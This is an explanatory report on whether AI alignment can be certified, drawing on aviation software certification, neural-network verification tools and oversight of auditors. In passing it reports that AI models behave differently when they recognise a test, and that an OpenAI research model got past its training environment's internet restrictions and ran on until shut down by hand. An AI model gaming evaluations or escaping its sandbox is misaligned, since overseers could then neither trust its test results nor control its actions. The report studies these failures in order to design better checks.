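# Certifying AI alignment: formal conditions, audit bodies and who checks the checkers

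## What it would mean to certify alignment

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Aviation authorities certify aircraft and their flight software, and passengers rely on those certificates without reading the code. Artificial intelligence has no settled equivalent, although people now give work to AI systems that write software, run experiments and act on computers for hours at a time with little supervision. Researchers and lawmakers have begun to ask whether a public authority could certify such systems as aligned, and what that certificate could be based on.

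An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers, users or society intend, including when nobody is testing it. Usage varies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading developers, defines alignment as the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. That definition is of little use to a certifying body, which needs a property that a given system either has or lacks. Such a property is difficult to certify because it includes how the system behaves outside any test.

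### Why a good test record is not enough

Developers gather most of their evidence about alignment by putting a model through many prepared situations and counting how often it behaves well. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) contrasts this kind of testing with proof, using sorting as an example. Programmers accept a sorting algorithm because someone can prove that it orders every permitted list, not because it has ordered many lists correctly. For any finite set of tests, there can be two systems, one aligned and the other not, that give identical answers on every test but differ on other inputs, so the test results cannot distinguish them.

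Ordinary software has this problem too, but AI models add to it because some of them can tell a test from real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures this ability, a model that detects an evaluation may behave well for that reason, or may behave badly because it treats the consequences as unreal, so the results can overstate or understate its alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on the alignment of a leading model. The model had remarked so often that it was in a test that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

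Real use also lasts longer than most tests and produces stranger situations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports on limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. Staff saw kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) object more generally to treating benchmark scores as evidence about alignment in deployment. They mean benchmarks that score a model's answers to fixed inputs, for truthfulness or instruction-following.

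A single failed test still refutes a claim of perfect behaviour, and a long run of successful tests can support a claim with a stated margin of error if the test conditions resemble those in which the system will be used.

### Specifications and the tools that check them

A specification is a written statement of what a system must or must not do, against which someone checks the system. A small specification for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, might require it to stop within 60 seconds of a halt order. An engineer would have to make this requirement more precise before checking it. The 60 seconds could start when an operator presses the button or when the order reaches the agent's computer. "Stop" could mean that the model produces no further output, or that every program the agent has launched also ends. If the agent starts a long file transfer and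 then produces no further output while the transfer continues, it meets the requirement under the first meaning of "stop" but not the second.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts specification, which defines the system's purpose, and verification, which assesses whether the system works as specified, under separate headings. Verification cannot repair a bad specification, because even a flawless check is worthless if the requirement is wrong. A competent committee could quickly agree on the wording of the halt order, but for alignment as a whole the wording is most of the difficulty. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (2022), imagined a mathematical theory precise enough for a computer to check a proof of the sentence "this system is fully aligned". That sentence would have to incorporate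 human values somehow, perhaps through another trained network, which would have its own faults. Another obstacle was the number of possible inputs, which Leike put at around 10<sup>10,000</sup> for GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that is tiny by current standards.

A verifying tool is software that checks whether a system meets a specification. The tool is sound if it never passes a system that fails the specification, and complete if it never rejects a system that meets it. Suppose the specification requires an agent to stop within 60 seconds of being ordered to. A tool reads the control program around the agent and passes the agent only if every step between the order and the stop has a guaranteed time limit and the limits add up to less than 60 seconds. This tool is sound because every agent it passes will stop in time. It is incomplete because it rejects an agent that always stops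 within five seconds if one step in the control program has no guaranteed limit.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a tool that rejects everything is sound and one that passes everything is complete. A safety authority will usually care more about soundness, because an incomplete tool forces some developers to redesign their systems, while an unsound one lets a dangerous system into use with official approval. Agarwal's central theorem is that no procedure can be sound, complete and reasonably fast when it has to certify alignment over unlimited inputs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a similar limit on general procedures, but adds that restricted systems and properties need not all be hard to verify. The halt order is one such restricted property.

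A certificate is restricted to an operating domain, the set of inputs and circumstances for which it is valid. A certificate that an agent obeys halt orders might cover one version of the agent, running in the developer's own data centre, with orders sent from a particular console. It would not apply to the same agent on a customer's laptop with no network connection. A narrower domain makes the requirement easier to establish but the certificate less useful, and much of the bargaining over any real scheme would probably concern how wide the domain should be.

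A certificate's domain also includes time, because developers keep changing their models. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues point out in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that further training on a few examples, even harmless ones, can erase a model's safety guardrails, so a pass on a fixed set of tests may not hold after the next update. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they are valid and expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

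### Proof, failure rate and procedure

A formal condition is a requirement stated precisely enough that a proof, a calculation or a fixed test procedure settles whether a system meets it. A certificate could rest on a proof that the system meets a condition, a statistical bound on how often it fails, or requirements for how the developer works. The halt order can take any of these forms, with a different meaning in each.

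A developer can prove the requirement by routing every request for model output through a gate, a small conventional program that the agent cannot alter, and proving a property of the gate. The developer does not have to prove anything about the agent's neural network. Suppose a halt order takes at most 5 seconds to register, the gate relies on an earlier permission for at most 30 seconds before checking again, and any output already under way finishes within 20 seconds. Then no output can appear more than 5 + 30 + 20 = 55 seconds after the order, whatever the agent is attempting. The bound covers every case in the operating domain, including untested ones, and holds even if the agent can recognise a test.

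OpenAI has built a system on roughly this plan. The company's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central service that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job still has permission to continue. The delay comes from a cache, a store of recent answers that spares the service from handling every request afresh. If Control Room fails, the software denies all requests. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the model because the code of individual research jobs changes too often to carry a critical protection. OpenAI states the 35-second figure, but a certificate of the proved kind would also need the derivation behind it and somebody to check that derivation.

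Even a perfect proof about the gate would cover only the 60 seconds after an order. In September 2026, before Control Room, an OpenAI research model got past the internet restrictions on its training environment. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system caught the behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued until someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. It had not stopped automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. The proof would not cover a delay like that, what the agent did before the order, or a program the agent had already started on another machine.

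In the statistical version, the authority first chooses δ, the highest probability of failure it will accept. A tester then gives halt orders at random moments in many separate runs and counts the late stops. If the true probability of a late stop were δ or higher, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs would be at most (1 − δ)<sup>*n*</sup>. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 3/δ runs. For a δ of one in 1,000, the tester needs 2,995 runs without a late stop. The certificate would then state, with 95 per cent confidence, that the agent stops late in fewer than one in 1,000 halts. For a δ of one in a million, the tester needs about three million runs without a late stop.

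This approach covers the whole agent, including the parts nobody can prove anything about. It needs only black-box access, in which the tester sees only a system's outputs; white-box access also shows its weights (the numbers set by training) and internal activity. However, the resulting figure does not show which halts fail. An operator that gives a million halt orders a year could see nearly 1,000 late stops within the permitted rate, and these might cluster in the emergencies the order exists for. The arithmetic also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, which is doubtful for an agent that behaves differently under test. Some methods make further assumptions. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a certificate of this general kind, assumes that results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). That holds for image classifiers but fails for large language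 models when the tester varies the spelling of the input.

A procedural condition applies to the developer. For the halt order, it might require the company to keep a written halt procedure, have a named person on duty with the power to give the order, rehearse a halt every month and log the times. The evidence consists of documents, records and interviews. A more demanding rule could require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to outsiders.

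Procedural conditions cover who watches the alerts and who decides, which a proof about the gate would miss in the September incident. But they may not cover how the agent behaves. Unless the rules also specify what must follow a bad result, a company can hold every rehearsal and file every record while its agent still takes 90 seconds to stop. Procedural conditions are also only partly formal. An inspector can establish whether a rehearsal took place, but two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, because that is a matter of judgement.

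A regulator could reasonably ask for a proof for the gate, a failure rate for the agent and a duty rota for the staff. It would then know a good deal about halting but rather little about alignment, because an agent that stops promptly every time might still have spent the previous hour on something its user never wanted.

### From a law to a certificate

A full certification regime involves several institutions. A legislature sets a general goal, for instance that people must be able to stop an AI agent promptly. A standards body turns the goal into criteria, such as that the agent must stop within 60 seconds, measured from the operator's console, with at most one late stop in 1,000. A verifying body, an organisation that checks a developer's system or claims, runs the trials or inspects the proof. An accreditor checks the verifying body. The standards body makes many of the substantive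 decisions, because "promptly" could mean ten seconds or ten minutes, and because the choice between requiring a proof, a failure rate or a procedure can be mistaken for technical drafting.

Actual arrangements often merge these roles or omit some of them. Under California's law, for example, the state itself designates the private checkers, called independent verification organizations. Much of the outside checking of leading AI developers has had no such chain behind it. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that developers who give outsiders non-public information typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They also found that these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

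People easily confuse certification with audit and accreditation, since all three produce a document from an outside body. A certificate for the agent would state that it meets the 60-second requirement. An audit is a systematic examination of a company's claims, records or systems by a qualified party, ending in a reported conclusion, which need not be a pass. An auditor might confirm a developer's claim that its agent stopped late in 12 of 10,000 rehearsals without deciding whether 12 is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the narrower job that auditors actually have. Accreditation is a formal statement by a higher body that a certifying or testing body is competent and independent, and it does not cover any particular agent.

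### Who verifies the verifier

Every check invites the question of who checks the checker, and for AI the question takes one form about software and another about organisations.

A verification tool is a program, and a bug in it can cause it to pass a system that fails. Engineers use the term trusted base for everything that must be correct for a proof's conclusion to hold. In the halt-order proof, this includes the program that checked the proof, the clock, the specification, and the assumptions that the order is delivered within 5 seconds and that no route to the model bypasses the gate. Engineers usually try to keep the trusted base small. A large and possibly faulty program can search for the proof, as long as a much smaller one checks each step. But the specification stays in the trusted base however small the checker is, and people have to judge whether it expresses what they wanted.

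A verifying body can also go wrong because it lacks skill or depends on fees from the company it examines. The standard response is to have another organisation oversee it. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for AI auditors and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The Board is a US non-profit corporation that sets standards for, inspects and disciplines the firms that audit public companies. The government would have final approval of the new AI body's standards.

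The chain of checkers is more likely to end in software than in organisations. A proof checker can be far simpler than the systems it helps to certify, perhaps short enough for a few people to read in full. Organisations do not get simpler further up the chain. An accreditor is about as hard to inspect as a laboratory, so the chain ends only at a body that answers to ministers, courts or voters. Good software does not remove the need for that body, because someone still has to decide which tool to trust and confirm that the system in use is the one that passed.

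Any scheme for certifying an AI system therefore has to specify which condition the system must meet, what evidence of this the checker accepts, who does the checking, and who checks the checker.

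## Aircraft software: proofs accepted as certification evidence

Civil aviation authorities have certified software for decades, and they accept mathematical proof as part of the evidence. They start from a numerical limit on how often an aircraft may fail, but developers do not have to show that the software itself meets that limit. Developers can use a proof in place of particular tests and reviews.

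### From one in a billion to a software level

US and European rules for large aircraft sort failures by severity. A catastrophic failure, one that would normally destroy the aircraft, may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators based this limit on a rough calculation from past accident rates. Serious accidents from all causes had occurred about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an airliner has around 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they limited each to a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours. Milder failures have looser limits. A "major" failure, which significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, may occur about once in 100,000 hours.

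Engineers apply these limits by assessing how bad the failure of each aircraft function would be. *Bounding the Black Box* traces this process to an industry guideline called ARP 4754. The software for each function then receives a level under DO-178C, a standard that the US organisation RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues as ED-12C. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. The International Federation of Airworthiness lists flight controls and autopilots as examples of level A, braking systems as level B, and in-flight entertainment as level E.

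The level determines how much evidence the developer has to produce. DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A, 26 for level D and none for level E. At level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. For some objectives, someone other than the author must check the work.

None of this yields a failure rate. Mechanical parts wear out more or less at random, so engineers can estimate how often they fail from service records. A software error is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the software receives inputs that trigger it. DO-178C warns engineers not to treat a software level as a failure rate in safety calculations. Developers could not measure the rate directly either, because showing that software meets a limit of one failure in a billion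 hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. The link between level A and that limit therefore rests on a judgement that disciplined development makes dangerous errors rare enough. Most of DO-178C's requirements are procedural conditions, in the sense used earlier.

The record supports that judgement. According to *Bounding the Black Box*, nobody has attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure in software developed and certified under the standard. But this record would not include a crash in which the software did what its specification required.

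DO-178C has legal force because aviation authorities recognise it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls it "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the airworthiness regulations. A company may propose another route, but if it chooses DO-178C, it must follow the standard in all applicable respects. It submits a plan, meets every objective for the assigned level and gives the FAA any supporting data on request. If it later modifies approved software, it has to analyse what the change could affect and repeat the relevant verification. An AI developer that retrains a model every few weeks would find it hard to do this for each new version.

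### What a proof can replace

RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, adapts those standards' objectives for developers who use formal methods, which are mathematically based techniques for specifying, developing or verifying software. According to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, DO-333 addresses three kinds of formal methods. Deductive methods use logical rules to prove that a program meets its specification. Model checking explores every state that a model of the system can reach. Abstract interpretation calculates a range wide enough to contain every value the program could produce.

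Suppose a routine must never command a rudder angle beyond 20 degrees. A developer would conventionally review the code, test it on selected inputs, including some at and just beyond the limit, and measure which parts of the code the tests ran. Under DO-333, the developer can instead prove that no input leads to a command beyond that limit. For that requirement, the proof can replace the code review and the separate tests of the routine. If the developer also shows that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them, the proof can replace the measurement of test coverage too.

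DO-333 attaches conditions to this credit. The developer must justify the method's soundness, and must state and justify every assumption. If the proof is about the source code, someone must show that the property still holds after the code is compiled into the program the aircraft runs. Some tests on the real hardware are still required, because a proof about code cannot establish that the processor and its connections behave as the proof assumes.

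Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, wrote that formal methods were expected to be "at least as good as" the conventional approach. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual routines with proofs in the A380's flight software, but the older rules required developers to justify doing so as an alternative method. According to the NASA study *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, DO-333 removed this requirement.

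A companion document, DO-330, sets out how to qualify the software that produces or checks these proofs, which means showing that it is reliable enough for its intended use. Developers must do this when they rely on a tool's output without checking it another way. The strictest of the five qualification levels, TQL-1, applies to a program that generates level A flight code, because it could insert an error into that code. A proof tool can only miss an error that is already there, so at level A it needs TQL-4 if the developer uses its results to drop other checks, and TQL-5 if it merely automates one check. This ranking is reasonable while other checks remain, but less so if the proof is the main evidence, because an error in the tool could then hide a catastrophic fault.

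NASA reported that formal methods tools had rarely gone through qualification, and it commissioned trial runs between 2014 and 2016. The contractor Kestrel Technology simulated the qualification of two tools, Java PathFinder and CodeHawk, and Rockwell Collins did the same for the model checker Kind 2.

### Proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

DO-178C suits software that people write from requirements, because a reviewer can trace each piece of code to the requirement it serves. Training a neural network sets thousands or billions of numbers, and no single number corresponds to a requirement. The best-known attempt to prove properties of a neural network meant for aircraft involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

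ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, uses the positions and speeds of the drone and another aircraft to advise the drone to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to report that it is clear of conflict. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified avionics. They then tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 internal nodes. Each output scores one possible piece of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but infinitely many possible encounters remained untested.

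Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented *Reluplex*, a tool that covers the encounters in between. Each of the 300 nodes adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies a function called a ReLU, which passes on a positive sum unchanged (the node is "on") or replaces a negative sum with zero (the node is "off"). If every node's state were fixed, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve easily. But 300 nodes have 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of states, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. The general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, though Reluplex avoids most of the combinations in practice.

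Reluplex searches for an input that violates the requirement, for instance one where a dangerously close aircraft leads to "clear of conflict". It treats the value entering each ReLU and the value leaving it as separate variables and temporarily ignores the rule that connects them. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, looks for values that satisfy the remaining equations and limits. Reluplex then checks whether these values obey the ReLU rule at each node. Where they do not, it corrects one of the two values and repairs any equation or limit that the correction has broken. If the values eventually satisfy the equations, the limits and the ReLU rule, the tool has found a counterexample. After correcting the same node five times, it splits the search into one case where the node is on and another where it is off. If every case ends in a contradiction, no violating input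 exists and the requirement holds.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy network small enough to check by hand. One input, *x*<sub>1</sub>, lies between 2 and 3, and the other, *x*<sub>2</sub>, between −1 and 1. The first node computes *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> and applies a ReLU. The second node multiplies the result by −2 and applies another ReLU, which gives the output. The output must never fall between 0.25 and 0.5.

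Suppose some input breaks this requirement. The first node can be off only if *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> is zero or less, but its smallest possible value is 2 − 1 = 1. The first node is therefore on and passes on at least 1, so the second node receives −2 or less. The second node can be on only if it receives zero or more, so it is off and the output is 0, which is below 0.25. This contradicts the supposition, so the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many permitted inputs.

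Reluplex also uses known limits to rule out cases in advance. In the toy network, the first node is always on because the minimum is 1. In the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the nodes was often enough for the limits to determine whether the rest were on or off. They checked ten requirements, seven of which are in the table in simplified form.

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Running time |
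|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
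| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The exact requirements are narrower than these descriptions. "Straight ahead and approaching" means an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of the nose, with both aircraft above stated speeds, so the proof does not cover an intruder at 1,900 feet.

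The counterexamples had different causes. For the last requirement in the table, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original lookup table, a fault that the developers planned to correct by retraining. The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, which the requirement did not allow for. The specification was therefore wrong, and Reluplex could not detect that kind of error.

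The networks were an early prototype, and these proofs did not lead to a certificate. The proofs also do not establish that a drone following the advice will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with work on that question.

The tools have since become far faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest that still uses the ACAS Xu networks. Combining the ten requirements with the networks gives 186 problems, and each tool had 116 seconds per problem. Three tools solved all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. The tools can also handle larger networks. The winning tool proved 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with more than 100 million weights, although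 *Bounding the Black Box* puts the limit of exact methods at a few thousand nodes. Each property covers only slight changes to a particular image, not everything the classifier might see.

The contest problem closest to conversational AI shows how far these methods are from proving alignment. It covers two tiny networks, each with 128 internal nodes, that sort sentences into two classes. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. The tools check whether the network still classifies a sentence correctly when someone rewords it. A developer could use such a network as a filter in front of a chatbot, but the proof would not cover the chatbot's answers. Even for these small networks, the two most successful tools found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 requirements.

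### When the verifying tool is wrong

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of digits, and round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 2<sup>24</sup> and then subtracting 2<sup>24</sup> gives 0, because the format cannot store 2<sup>24</sup> + 1. The order of operations can therefore change the answer. Reluplex performs millions of floating-point operations. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored the original equations if it grew too large, but acknowledged that this "does not guarantee soundness".

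Rounding errors can make a verification tool's proof wrong. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found images that a network misclassified even though a tool had declared that none existed. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, identified a problem that more careful arithmetic inside the tool would not solve. Tools analyse the network as a mathematical object, but an aircraft or data centre runs a version whose rounding depends on the hardware and on the order in which it adds numbers. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave well in theory but badly in a particular computing environment, and every tool they tested was vulnerable. A developer is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, so the result matters more where a certifying body has reason to distrust the supplier. Both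 papers mention number formats with controlled rounding as a possible remedy.

Tools also have ordinary bugs. In the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a counterexample they claimed to have found. Most of these failures came from one unfinished program, and the winner had only one while solving more than 3,000 problems. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they generally discover that a tool has wrongly passed a network only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. An error that all the tools share would go unnoticed. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this by hiding known counterexamples in 206 test problems, and it exposed bugs in three well-established tools.

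An authority could examine the verifying tool itself, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers direct verification of a mature tool close to infeasible because the software is so large and complicated. It is more practical for the tool to write down its proof so that a much simpler program can check it, an older idea from proof-carrying code. If the tool finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists needs a proof, and Isac and colleagues extended a tool called Marabou to produce one.

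Their proof is a tree, with a branch for each split and a contradiction at the end of each branch. In the toy network, the last branch assumed that both nodes were on, and its proof is a list of five multipliers, −2, 1, 0, −2 and 0, one for each equation. Without having to search, the checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results, which shows that the second node receives −2*x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub>. Since *x*<sub>1</sub> is at least 2 and *x*<sub>2</sub> at most 1, this input is at most −2, but the branch requires it to be at least zero. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints is contradictory.

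Producing proofs for the ACAS Xu networks added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average, and checking a proof usually took much less time than finding it. Such proofs would be especially useful with a tool like Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 contest with no incorrect results. Its creator describes it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the code from a person's instructions. Perhaps nobody has read that code closely, so an authority might reasonably hesitate to qualify the program.

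The checker also needs to be checked. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* recounts that the first one, written in C++, raised the same doubts about rounding and bugs as the tools it was meant to check. Researchers then built a checker and proved it sound. According to *PICID* (2025), this was still the only formally verified checker for such proofs, it worked only for small networks, and no more than a handful of tools produced proofs. The proofs can also become very large, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a way to remove unnecessary steps. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the contest. Even a perfectly checked proof would not solve the problem Szász and colleagues raised unless it also covered the arithmetic of the computer that runs the network.

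### Guidance for machine learning in aircraft

Aviation authorities and manufacturers have been working on rules for neural networks since 2019, when EUROCAE and the US standards body SAE International set up a joint committee. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the difficulty from the manufacturers' side. Machine learning infers a function from data, whereas under the existing method engineers are expected to code it from requirements. The committee's planned standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is a process standard like DO-178C. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also overseen a two-year research project on "learning assurance", which looked for concrete ways for a developer to show that it had trained a network properly.

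EUROCAE (2025) opened a draft of ED-324 to public comment in August 2025. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month set a publication target of June 2026, and EUROCAE scheduled the supporting information for June 2027. Even on that timetable, manufacturers would have had the standard for only a few months by the end of 2026 and would still be waiting for much of the explanatory material. Work on the standard, which covers networks with fixed and fairly narrow jobs, had taken seven years to reach that point.

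### Delegation and the 737 MAX

The FAA does not have enough engineers to examine every part of every new aircraft, and US law allows it to delegate. Under Organization Designation Authorization, it authorises a manufacturer to run a unit of its own employees who check compliance on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members while the company was developing the 737 MAX, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw the unit. The FAA kept some decisions for itself at the start of the project and handed more of them to the unit as development went on.

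The new aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software used one sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

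MCAS behaved as its requirements specified. The mistake was in the earlier judgement of severity, on which the rest of the evidence depends. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. During development, Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful at low speeds, raising the movement it could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Even a flawless proof that the code met its requirements would not have corrected any of these problems.

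Several investigations examined why the FAA had not caught the error. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash. According to the House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this. The committee also obtained a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of the unit members who responded said they had perceived potential "undue pressure".

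Not all investigators blamed delegation itself. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and should continue, with improvements. The FAA could hardly have replaced Boeing's specialists with its own. But delegation works only if the people checking can report problems without risking their careers, and if the regulator knows enough to ask about the right aircraft system.

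Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve individual members of a manufacturer's unit and assign them advisers from its own staff. Before it delegates a decision about a critical design feature, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their systems, and managers who interfere with unit members face penalties. The Act also created a panel of outside experts to review how manufacturers run their units. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not removed them, because the company still influenced unit members' pay and furlough ranking.

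## A theorem against a general alignment certificate, and its limits

An aviation authority certifies one piece of software at a time, against written requirements and for a known use. A general alignment certificate would have to be available for any AI system and cover anything a user might ask of it. Agarwal argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no practical procedure could reliably issue such certificates. The first version, *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (March 2026), gave three reasons, including that a system's behaviour does not reveal its internal goals. The revised version relies on two theorems, one about computing time and one about evidence.

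Agarwal treats an AI system as a function that turns each input into an output. An alignment objective gives every system a score between 0 and 1, and a system counts as aligned if its score reaches a chosen pass mark. Being aligned must be a semantic property, meaning that it depends on what the system computes and not on how its code or weights are arranged. It must also be non-trivial, meaning that some systems have it and others don't. Agarwal assumes for the sake of argument that somebody has specified the objective precisely, although nobody has done this for human values.

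A verification procedure examines a system and answers "aligned" or "unaligned". Agarwal requires it to be sound and complete over all possible inputs, and tractable, meaning that it runs in polynomial time. Its running time can then grow no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. If the time grows with the square of the number of weights, for example, doubling that number quadruples the time. An exponential procedure might take twice as long with every extra node, so it soon becomes too slow to use.

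### The cost of checking every input

The first theorem uses the fact that neural networks can encode logic puzzles. In these puzzles, the solver must determine whether some choice of true or false for each letter satisfies a long list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". An engineer can build a ReLU network whose output reaches 1 only when its inputs describe a solution, so a tool that could always tell whether the output stays below 1 could also tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

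Such puzzles belong to a class of problems called NP, in which a proposed solution is quick to check even if it is slow to find. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. When they presented Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-hard. If most computer scientists are right, a tool that is never wrong about such networks must sometimes be slow.

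Turing-complete systems, which can carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory, are harder to certify. Some questions about them are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every case correctly in finite time. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose some program always predicted this correctly. Someone could then write a second program that obtains the prediction about itself and does the opposite, running for ever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". The prediction would be wrong, so the predictor cannot exist.

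Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to every non-trivial semantic property of programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the example of a program that must never open a safe. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P internally and opens the safe if P ever stops. The new program is safe exactly when P never stops, so a tool that could always recognise safe programs would solve the halting problem.

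The hard cases can look harmless. One of Pérez-Acle's programs checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. It passed a test on every even number up to about two million.

Agarwal cites proofs that transformers, the networks behind language models, are Turing-complete under idealised conditions such as unlimited numerical precision, but acknowledges that deployed models are not. For a deployed model, the first theorem therefore implies that a general check is slow in the worst case, not that it is impossible.

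### What finitely many answers can settle

The second theorem concerns a tool that tests a system by giving it inputs and reading the outputs. In polynomial time, the tool can try only finitely many inputs, and, as the first section explained, an aligned system and a misaligned one can give identical outputs for all of them. To stay sound, the tool must reject both, so it is incomplete.

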